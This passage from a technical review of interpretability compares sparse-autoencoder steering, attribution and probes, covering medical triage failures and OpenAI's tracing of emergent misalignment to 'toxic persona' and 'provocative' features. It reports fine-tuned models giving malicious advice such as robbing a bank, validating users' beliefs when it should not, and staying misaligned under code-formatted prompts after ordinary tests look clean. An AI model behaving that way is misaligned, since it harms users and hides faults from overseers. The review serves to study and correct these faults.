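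The comparison is also biased in the SAE's favor. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The SAE's 0.546 is an average over only the remaining concepts, while the other methods were tested on all of them. An engineer who wanted to steer toward one of the removed concepts would need another method.

Still, the filter helped, using information that labels don't contain. An output score comes from a small intervention experiment in which researchers amplify a feature once and see what the model does. This takes only one model run per feature, so an engineer can easily try it before steering real answers. But the score covers only one word after one neutral prompt. AxBench also tests whether a method can introduce a topic, whereas the engineer's model already talks about refunds and needs to get the policy right.

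### Ranking features with SHAP

The engineer could ignore the labels and rank features by attribution, as OpenAI researchers did with a gradient method when they traced misaligned answers. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested how well such rankings predict the effects of changing SAE features. They used GPT-2 small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and sentences from film reviews.

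The researchers first trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network, to predict from the feature activations whether a review is positive. They then used SHAP and two gradient methods to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction. To measure each feature's real effect, they changed one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself and recorded how far the logit of "wonderful" moved relative to that of "awful". The attributions therefore explained the probes rather than the language model in which the effects were measured.

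Xie and Al-Moubayed compared rankings of 116 features using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With the neural network probe, correlations between the three attribution methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Some agreement is expected because all three compare a sentence with the same background sentences. With the linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical. The attributions agreed much less with the measured effects. SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the neural network. Their correlations with direction, meaning whether a feature made "wonderful" more or less likely, were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero.

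The result for direction makes SHAP look worse than it is. With the linear probe, a feature's SHAP score is again its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in the background sentences. The researchers averaged these scores over 2,000 test sentences. Because the test and background sentences come from the same set of reviews, a feature's average activation is nearly the same in both, and which is higher is mostly chance. The sign of the averaged score is therefore nearly random, whatever the feature does. The probe's weights alone predicted direction at 0.41.

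A fairer test scores each sentence separately and includes only the features active in it. On 100 sentences, SHAP's average correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These results are better than those from the averaged scores, but the correlations are still too weak to use for choosing a feature.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits with a known effect on sentiment. They added a phrase such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, and deleted the only emotional word from others. They checked whether attribution could pick out the features whose activation had changed, using AUROC, the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If this is generally true, attribution will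 be least useful when a model leaves something out, such as when a medical model misses an emergency.

These results come from one layer of a very small model (124 million parameters) on a single task, and the probes were right only about three quarters of the time. Even the 0.256 figure is uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

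### Labels from Stack Exchange

The case for SAE steering became stronger in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen changed how to label features and how strongly to steer with them. They took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each feature's strongest examples. They counted a feature as present in a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. A tag became a feature's label if the feature was present in most posts with the tag and few without it. They also required an output score of at least 0.001 and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

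AxBench had used one steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature. They tried 20 strengths with 20 answers at each, or 400 trial answers per feature, and tested the chosen strength on answers they had held back.

With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored about as high as LoRA had on AxBench, and well above the simple method of comparing average activations. But LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts, and Stack Exchange tags may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and it still beat SAE steering. Prompting and SAE steering did almost equally well at introducing the concept, so most of the remaining gap between them must come from fluency and following instructions.

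When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score, performance fell only modestly. This is evidence that activation patterns can identify good features for steering. A carefully chosen label for a concrete topic may be enough, although the researchers still needed hundreds of interventions to find the right steering strength. They also couldn't steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B well with this method.

### Selecting features by their neighbours

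Many methods steer with a hundred or more features at once. They usually rank features by how much their activation differs between examples of wanted and unwanted text, then use the top ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (August 2026) showed in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that adding more of the top-ranked features soon stops helping and sometimes makes the results worse. They also made 32 sets that kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with a random choice from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these sets worked better than the original top 100. A few of the 32 might have done so by luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking is wrong.

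Their explanation is that SAEs often split one concept among several similar features. Some of these may rank low because they are less active, even though steering with them works. The researchers therefore added features whose directions were close to those of the top-ranked ones, giving less weight to less similar features. They tested this with four ranking methods, two models and three tasks, such as making text less toxic. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, typically by about 1 percentage point and at most by 4.5. They did not compare their method with prompting.

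In September, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights could reveal how hard a feature is to steer. They studied features related to refusing harmful requests, after discarding those that had almost no effect on the output. For each remaining feature $f$, they looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate $B$ by 10 percentage points:

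$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0, f) \ge 0.10\}.$$

Features with many close neighbours tended to need less steering. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$ (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles), pushing by $\alpha$ along one also pushes by $\alpha c$ along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, they add to the effect. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between the crowding around a feature and the steering strength it needed was −0.546. The strongest correlation in Llama-3.1-8B was −0.266. In Qwen3-8B, crowding and the strength needed showed no relationship among the features that responded to steering.

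An engineer could use these measures to decide which features to try first, but not how strongly to steer them. Khan and colleagues found that the measures ranked features by how hard they were to steer but explained almost none of the variation in the steering strengths. They also left side effects for later work, which is an important gap because a feature may be easy to steer precisely because steering it changes many others.

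### Prompting and side effects

The broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), does measure side effects. It tested 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Besides checking whether the concept appeared, it measured changes in fluency, mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, resistance to misuse and other abilities, and averaged eleven of these into a single side-effect score.

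Prompting still leads on this broader test. Some newer steering methods beat it on AxBench's overall score, but any that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. One of the best, A-PSR, learns a direction from examples and varies its strength from token to token. In one test on the smaller model, it raised the concept rating by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting. But it also lowered the rating for how well answers addressed the instruction by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11.

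Yang and colleagues tested two SAE methods. One chooses a feature by its label, and the other by how well the feature's activity identifies the concept. On the smaller model, neither raised the AxBench score by as much as 0.1. Neither used output scores or Jørgensen and Hansen's labels, so the side effects of the improved versions that use them remain unknown. All of these comparisons used models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the best current ones.

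Prompting has an advantage over steering because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering's advantage is that an engineer can adjust its strength smoothly, but Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in products. They see more value in it for research, where researchers can steer a feature to check whether its label is right.

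## Correcting missed emergencies in medical triage

Getting a topic into an answer is easier than getting the answer right, which requires a different correction for each case. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make such corrections in medical triage, which is deciding which patients need help urgently. They took two language models that missed most of the dangerous cases, checked whether the danger could still be detected from one model's activations, and tried four ways of using the models' internals to fix the misses.

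The data consisted of 400 short texts. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those described a hazard, such as an overdose or a severe allergic reaction. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained a hazard. Each model wrote a free-text recommendation, and software counted the hazard as detected if the recommendation included a phrase like "call 911" or "call your doctor".

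Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computations through 33,732 labelled concepts that people can inspect and change. It detected 35% of hazards but flagged 30% of benign cases, so it barely distinguished hazards from benign cases.

Some of Qwen's misses were counted only because the software didn't recognise advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A broader list of phrases raised Qwen's detection rate to 73% and cut its misses from 79 to 39. The steering results use the narrower list, so a "corrected" miss may just be the same advice in different words.

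### What the probe could read

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Given an activation $h$, the probe in this study computed

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training chose $w$ and $b$ to match the physicians' labels and left the language model alone. Basu and colleagues averaged Qwen's activations over all the tokens in a case and tested each probe on cases that it hadn't seen. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982, so it scored a random hazard above a random benign case about 98% of the time.

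They subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from this 98% and call the 53-point difference a "knowledge-action gap". But the two numbers aren't comparable, because a detection rate also depends on how dangerous a case must look before the model recommends urgent care. A model could rank every case perfectly and still detect only 45% of hazards if it set that threshold too high. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, and Qwen's answers were right for 70%.

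That is still a large difference, but it doesn't show that Qwen had identified which patients were in danger. A probe at layer 0, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 0.964, so much of the signal must be in the wording of the cases. The probe also learned from hundreds of labelled examples which wording goes with a hazard, whereas Qwen had only a short instruction.

The probe may also have detected who wrote the text, since hazards made up 66% of the physician's cases and 6% of the real messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Basu and colleagues don't report separate results for the two sources, but we can use their overall figure to limit how much the source explains. The data contain 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a benign case, and the probe ranked about 680 of them the wrong way round. The physician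 wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the errors were among those, the probe ranked 92% of them correctly, so it did much more than recognise the source. For the 2,256 pairs of two real messages, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 70%.

Even a perfect probe for danger wouldn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is high when a case is dangerous, and the second determines whether the model recommends urgent care. If nothing later in the network uses the first number, a probe can predict danger perfectly from it, but raising it won't change any recommendation. More generally, if the recommendation depends on the activation along a direction $u$, adding $\alpha$ times the probe's direction $w$ changes the activation along $u$ by $\alpha\,(w \cdot u)$. This change is zero when the two directions are at right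 angles, which the probe's training doesn't prevent.

### Four attempts at correction

The table shows what happened to the missed and the detected hazards. The results for Steerling cover only the physician's cases.

| Method | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts turned off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| SAE features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
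| Patching, strength 1 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Steering vector, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

For concept steering, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard and set them to chosen values. Oddly, the value they report as best was zero, which turned the hazard concepts off. Turning off random concepts corrected even more misses, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

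Under the random control, Steerling detected 44 of the 132 hazards, or a third. If it had flagged a third of the cases at random, it would have corrected about a third of its misses and lost about two thirds of its detections. It actually corrected 31% and lost 62%. Disturbing the concepts therefore seems to have done little more than change answers at random in a model that was already close to guessing.

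Basu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to Steerling's prompt telling it to watch for signs of urgency, such as drug interactions and allergic reactions. They show the result only in a chart, with no numbers in the text. They didn't try the sentence on Qwen, so their study can't show whether prompting would have beaten the methods that worked best.

Of the SAE's 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. The researchers set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards, then to twice that level, and none of the 144 results changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the altered features.

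A weak SAE is another possible explanation. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, which is fewer than four tokens per feature. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so the SAE was hardly sparse, and 20 features were a small part of what it used to rebuild the activation. The paper says that no ready-made SAE existed for this model, but Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, hosts one with 131,072 features. The edit may also have never reached the model. Rebuilding activations with an imperfect SAE usually disturbs the output a little, yet even the random control changed nothing. Testing a feature known to affect Qwen's answers would have shown whether edits were reaching the model.

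The last two methods are nearly the same. What Basu and colleagues call patching doesn't copy an activation from another run. Like their steering vector, it adds a multiple of

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}} \rVert},$$

the direction from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. They patched at layer 22 and steered at layer 23, in both cases at the last token. At strength 5, the net gains were 11 and 10 cases. These are better read as one success found twice than as two methods that each partly worked.

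At strength 1, patching, the steering vector and a random direction all had about the same effect. This may be because Qwen's original answers were sampled randomly, while the steered ones always used the most likely next token. That difference alone could have changed a dozen results.

The results at higher strengths are more promising. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections, so the steering vector's net gain of 10 was probably not just the effect of a large disturbance. But the researchers tested only one random direction, and they ran out of computing time before they could test it at strength 10, where the steering vector did best.

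They also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they had used to build it. A vector fitted to 144 cases in 3,584 dimensions will partly reflect peculiarities of those cases, so it would probably correct fewer misses among new patients. They could easily have checked this by building the vector from half of the hazards and testing it on the rest.

### The price of 19 corrections

At strength 10, steering corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections. If losing a detection does $r$ times as much harm as leaving a miss uncorrected, the net benefit is $19 - 4r$, which is zero at $r = 4.75$. Both errors leave a patient without a warning, so $r$ would be 1 if all hazards were equally serious, but they included heart emergencies as well as privacy concerns and patients not taking their prescriptions. If steering caught more privacy problems and missed more heart attacks, it could do more harm than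 good.

The trade also depends on how good the model is to begin with. Write $s$ for the share of hazards it detects before steering. If steering always corrected 24% of misses and lost 6% of detections, the change in the detection rate would be

$$0.24(1 - s) - 0.06s,$$

which is negative once $s$ is above 0.8. A better model has fewer misses to correct and more detections to lose.

False alarms could matter more than either, and Basu and colleagues don't report what steering did to the benign cases. The vector points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it may make Qwen recommend a doctor more often whether or not there is a hazard. Suppose a clinic gets 1,000 messages, of which 60 contain a hazard, about the same proportion as in the real messages. A net gain of 15 per 144 hazards would mean about 6 more detections. If a missed hazard is as bad as five false alarms, 31 extra false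 alarms, only about 3% of the benign messages, would cancel the benefit.

### Other tests of reading and steering

The closest independent test is *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), which used 1,273 medical exam questions and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Liu looked at questions that the model usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe recognised these failures with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% from always giving the more common answer.

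Liu tried 29 versions of steering, and none reliably improved accuracy. Unlike in the SAE test on Qwen, broken software can't explain this failure, because the same code successfully steered refusals. In the three versions Liu checked in detail, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers but did at least as much harm as good. Removing the failure direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The direction seems to overlap with something the model needs in order to answer correctly. A small neural network trained to adjust the activations did better, correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

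The token position a probe reads from can also matter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, gave three models 60 triage cases as multiple-choice questions. Probes on activations over the case text could identify emergencies with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model. Probes at the token where the model chooses its answer scored lower, with 0.87 and 0.84 in two Gemma models and 0.53, about chance, in Qwen3-8B. Basu and colleagues probed activations averaged over all tokens but steered at the last one, so their probe may have found information that wasn't available where they intervened.

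A single direction may also capture too little of what determines the output. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a probe that predicted quite well how undecided a model was about its next action. Steering along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering along a random direction. When the researchers replaced the model's whole state over the last 12 tokens of its reasoning with the state from a run that favoured a different action, the model switched to that action in 20.8% of cases.

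Probe quality could also be part of the explanation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing directions linked to models abandoning their answers. Removing directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and a high score clearly doesn't guarantee that an intervention will work.

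*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows this with questions about places and events that don't exist. Probes on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model separated fake from real with an AUROC of 1. But adding the difference between the average activations for fake and real questions made the model invent more answers. A direction built partly from the output weights for words typical of refusals worked much better. On new questions with plausible-sounding fakes, it raised refusals from 13% to 60%, and it caused only one wrong refusal among 55 real questions.

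The same researchers found one direction that could both detect and control whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks. So information that can be read from a model can sometimes be used to control it, but we have to intervene to find out. Galeone and colleagues had hoped that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions would predict which behaviours could be steered, but it didn't.

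### Changing the threshold or adding an alarm

If a model ranks patients well but recommends urgent care too rarely, telling it how to weigh the two kinds of error may be enough. Suppose a missed emergency is $r$ times as costly as an unnecessary referral. The model should then refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above

$$\frac{1}{1 + r},$$

or 1 in 11 when $r = 10$. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested this idea after another study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught only 48% of emergencies. They asked several models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99.

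When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The threshold can't have been the whole problem, since lowering it would normally cause some extra referrals. They also found that GPT-5-mini hardly responded to such instructions when its reasoning was turned off, so the method might not work on a model like Qwen 2.5 7B. The stronger models they tested, including Claude Fable 5, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies without any such instruction, with false-alarm rates between 12% and 28%.

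Another option is to leave the model's answer alone and use the probe as an alarm. Basu and colleagues suggest sending cases to a human when the probe disagrees with the model. Liu similarly used a probe to decide which exam questions the model should leave unanswered. The model's accuracy on the 60% of questions it still answered was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than without the probe. For an alarm to work, the probe must stay accurate on new cases, but the model doesn't have to use the information that the probe reads. Checking that accuracy for triage means testing the probe on real messages, and 12 hazards are too few to do that well.

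## Tracing misaligned answers to internal features at OpenAI

The triage researchers picked the SAE features most associated with hazards, and changing 20 of them at once had no effect. OpenAI researchers had more success in December 2025 when they investigated emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to do one narrow thing badly starts to behave badly in general. They used attribution to shortlist features, then steered the model with each one to find out which mattered.

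Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (training it further on a small, specialised dataset) to write insecure code led it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car advice is asked for ten quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion is to rob a bank.

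### Features that became more active

Wang and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had strengthened something GPT-4o already contained. On 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they measured how much fine-tuning raised the average activation of each of an SAE's 2.1 million features. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, then tried the 40 most effective at a range of strengths, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. This left ten features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned up and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when turned down.

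The strongest of the ten features responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. In their account, imitating a bad character makes wrong advice more likely, so fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens that character and the rest of its behaviour. In support of this, turning up the toxic persona feature in the original model made the model better at predicting every bad-advice dataset.

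The size of the rise in activation was a poor guide to which features mattered. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th, and six of the other nine ranked between 249th and 573rd. One reason is that fine-tuning changes many things at once. A model fine-tuned on bad health advice may also use more medical terms or a more confident tone, and the features for these become more active whether or not they make its answers malicious. A small rise can also matter a lot if later layers respond strongly to it, and comparing activations doesn't measure that response.

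Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same weakness in four open models. From the features whose activation had changed most, they picked 126 with labels that suggested a link to misalignment, such as manipulation or sarcasm. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when turned up, but a feature's rank by change in activation did not correlate with how well it steered the model toward misalignment. All the candidates came from near the top of the ranking, which makes a correlation harder to detect. In three of the models, random features from the same part of the ranking caused almost no misalignment.

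### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) wanted a ranking that took the model's response into account. It also had to work on a single model, since an engineer may not have a well-behaved version to compare with.

Take a prompt and a bad answer $C$ that the model gave to it. The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $C$, so a higher loss means a less likely answer. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, in a middle layer, and let $d_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, with length 1. The projection $p = a_t \cdot d_i$ measures how much of that direction the activation contains. Write $\bar{p}$ for its average over a wide range of prompts. If the feature helped to produce $C$, then replacing $p$ with $\bar{p}$ and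 leaving the rest of the activation alone should raise the loss. The change is

$$\Delta L = L(\bar{p}) - L(p).$$

Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each feature, and the SAE has about two million. The researchers therefore estimated it from the gradient $g_t$, which gives the slope of the loss in every direction at once. The slope along feature $i$ is $g_t \cdot d_i$, and the replacement moves the projection by $\bar{p} - p$. Multiplying the slope by the distance gives the first-order approximation, which is the feature's attribution at token $t$:

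$$\delta_{i,t} = (g_t \cdot d_i)\,(\bar{p} - p) \approx \Delta L.$$

If a feature is 4 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.5, its attribution is (−0.5) × (−4) = 2. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 2, making the bad answer about seven times less likely.

The researchers then averaged $\delta_{i,t}$ over all the tokens in the prompt. Some features would still score highly for uninteresting reasons, because they make any sensible answer more likely. To cancel these out, the researchers took a good answer $C'$ that the same model had given to the same prompt, and subtracted its attribution. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the score is

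$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big[\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C')\big],$$

which they averaged over many pairs of answers. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations in the formula are identical and only the gradients differ. The score therefore estimates how far the feature tilted the model towards the bad answer and away from the good one. It leaves out anything the feature does while the model is writing the answer.

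Using the gradient alone would produce a different ranking. For example, a second feature could lower the loss by 2 per unit, four times as much as the first, yet have an attribution of zero because it was at its average level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features that could push a model towards an answer, and attribution for finding those that did. For the same reason, they think it best to compute attribution on answers the model wrote itself.

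### When the slope misleads

The approximation assumes that the slope stays about the same from the current activation to the average. This can fail with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Suppose a feature feeds into a sigmoid at $x = 6$ and its average is 0. The curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the approximation predicts that returning the feature to its average would lower the output by 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. The output actually falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.50, which is more than 30 times the predicted drop.

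For a method that makes a shortlist, underestimates like this are worse than overestimates, because the steering test exposes a feature that scores too high but is never run on one that scores too low. According to *AtP* (2024), important components can get low scores because attention is saturated, like the sigmoid at 6, or because large positive and negative effects cancel. The estimates can be rough even in less extreme cases. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), attribution scores for connections inside a language model accounted for only 27% of the variation in the effects of actually changing them.

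Integrated gradients can refine the estimate here too. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at 1, 3 and 5 gives about 0.083 and a predicted drop of 0.497, which is almost exactly right. However, each extra point requires another gradient calculation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. It replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from rules for each type of layer, some of which treat the nonlinear parts of a calculation as constants. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on the name-copying task with Mary and John. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with relevance propagation.

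Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead correct the estimate for curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. They also divide the size of this correction by the size of the original estimate to get a warning score. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the sigmoid example the score is about 3, so an engineer would know not to trust the estimate of 0.015. A single correction raises the estimate only to 0.06, but correcting in three smaller steps raises it to 0.45.

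Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients and relevance propagation but used the plain approximation. Their shortlists may therefore have missed some important features.

### Two bad behaviours and one feature

Their first study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers to prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, then shortlisted the 100 features with the highest scores. Many of these features were obviously connected with misalignment, and the words closest to their directions included "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

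The researchers then steered with every feature on the list, turning each one down in the misaligned model to see whether its answers improved, and up in a separate, well-behaved model to see whether its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. They also steered with random features to see how much change to expect from steering in general.

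The second study followed the same steps for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, this time with 148 pairs of answers.

In both studies, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the model in either direction than the activation list did, and the average effect was larger. Many of the effects were outside the typical range for random features. The researchers present these comparisons in charts, without counts or averages in the text, so it's hard to say how much better attribution was. The steering results weren't used to compute the attribution scores, so the comparisons test whether the scores predict the effects of an intervention.

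The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also worsened the well-behaved model more than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Long political arguments activate it most, but steering with it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature. An engineer searching the labels for something about flattering users would probably have skipped it.

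These two figures measure how well the feature causes bad behaviour, but a company with a misaligned model needs to stop that behaviour, and a feature that can cause it can't always be used to stop it. Vetter and colleagues turned down the features that had caused the most misalignment in two of their models, but this didn't consistently repair the misaligned versions. Turning down a different feature in one of the same models cut misalignment to about 1%. So the test in the misaligned model matters, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing found many features that passed it.

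### Side effects and lasting repair

The two studies measured only the behaviours the researchers wanted to change, not whether the steered models could still give good medical explanations, write code or refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI had already compared steering to a "blunt instrument" and warned that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them off.

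The OpenAI researchers also didn't attempt a lasting repair. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to build the correction into training. They used steering tests to choose 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice with a penalty for moving those features in the harmful direction. A strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty, tested across six topics, cut misalignment by 93% on average and added less than 3 percentage points of incoherence. Penalising random features, or features chosen only by their change in activation, helped less or not at all.

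But when the researchers trained the model for several more rounds, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could now steer the model. Blocking one route had left others available, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower, but an engineer can't list in advance every feature the model might use.

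In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small group of persona directions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. The model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, which would be a serious drawback if that behaviour were useful. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

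### Features that restore good behaviour

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a companion study from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Turning some of them back up, instead of turning a harmful feature down, made misaligned models behave well again. Many of these features respond to advice, explanations or answers to questions, which are typical of a helpful assistant.

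Many of the features that best reduced misalignment in the misaligned model caused little misalignment when the researchers turned them down in the original model. A search limited to features that can cause bad behaviour would miss them.

The feature whose activation had fallen furthest was the most effective. It is especially active just before the assistant starts to answer, and OpenAI called it the "assistant persona" feature. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. Every other feature that repaired the models made them less coherent. In this case, comparing activations identified the best correction, although the other nine strongest features ranked between 66th and 950th in that comparison.

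The attribution formula could also find a feature like this. If the feature is below its average and raising it would make the bad answer less likely, its score is positive. The engineer should then turn it up instead of down. However, if fine-tuning has lowered the feature on every prompt and the average comes from the fine-tuned model, the feature will be near its average and score close to zero. A comparison with the original model would still reveal it, so it makes sense to use both methods when both models are available.

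Vetter and colleagues also repaired models by restoring weakened features. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, for example, turning up a feature about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. None of their repairs made the models more coherent.

### Fine-tuning on good examples

A company that has found emergent misalignment may not need to identify any features to correct it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original problem, worked nearly as well, with 0.5% of answers still misaligned. They conclude that a few hundred good examples are enough to restore alignment on their main test.

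On a broader set of tests, the rates of some kinds of bad behaviour were still slightly above normal after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Examples from an unrelated topic seem to stop the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing the original habit.

Retraining can also leave misalignment that ordinary tests don't detect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, like the insecure code in its training data, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model.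 A company that relies on retraining should therefore also test the model with prompts that resemble the bad training data.

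## Editing a stored fact where tracing says it is held

Suppose the engineer discovers that his model still tells customers they have 14 days to return an item, when the company now allows 30. Retraining the model to change one number seems wasteful, so he might edit a few weights instead. The best-known editing methods, called locate-then-edit, first look for the layers that hold a fact and then rewrite weights there. In 2023, researchers found that the location identified in the first step barely predicts where an edit will work.

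### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. The method compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

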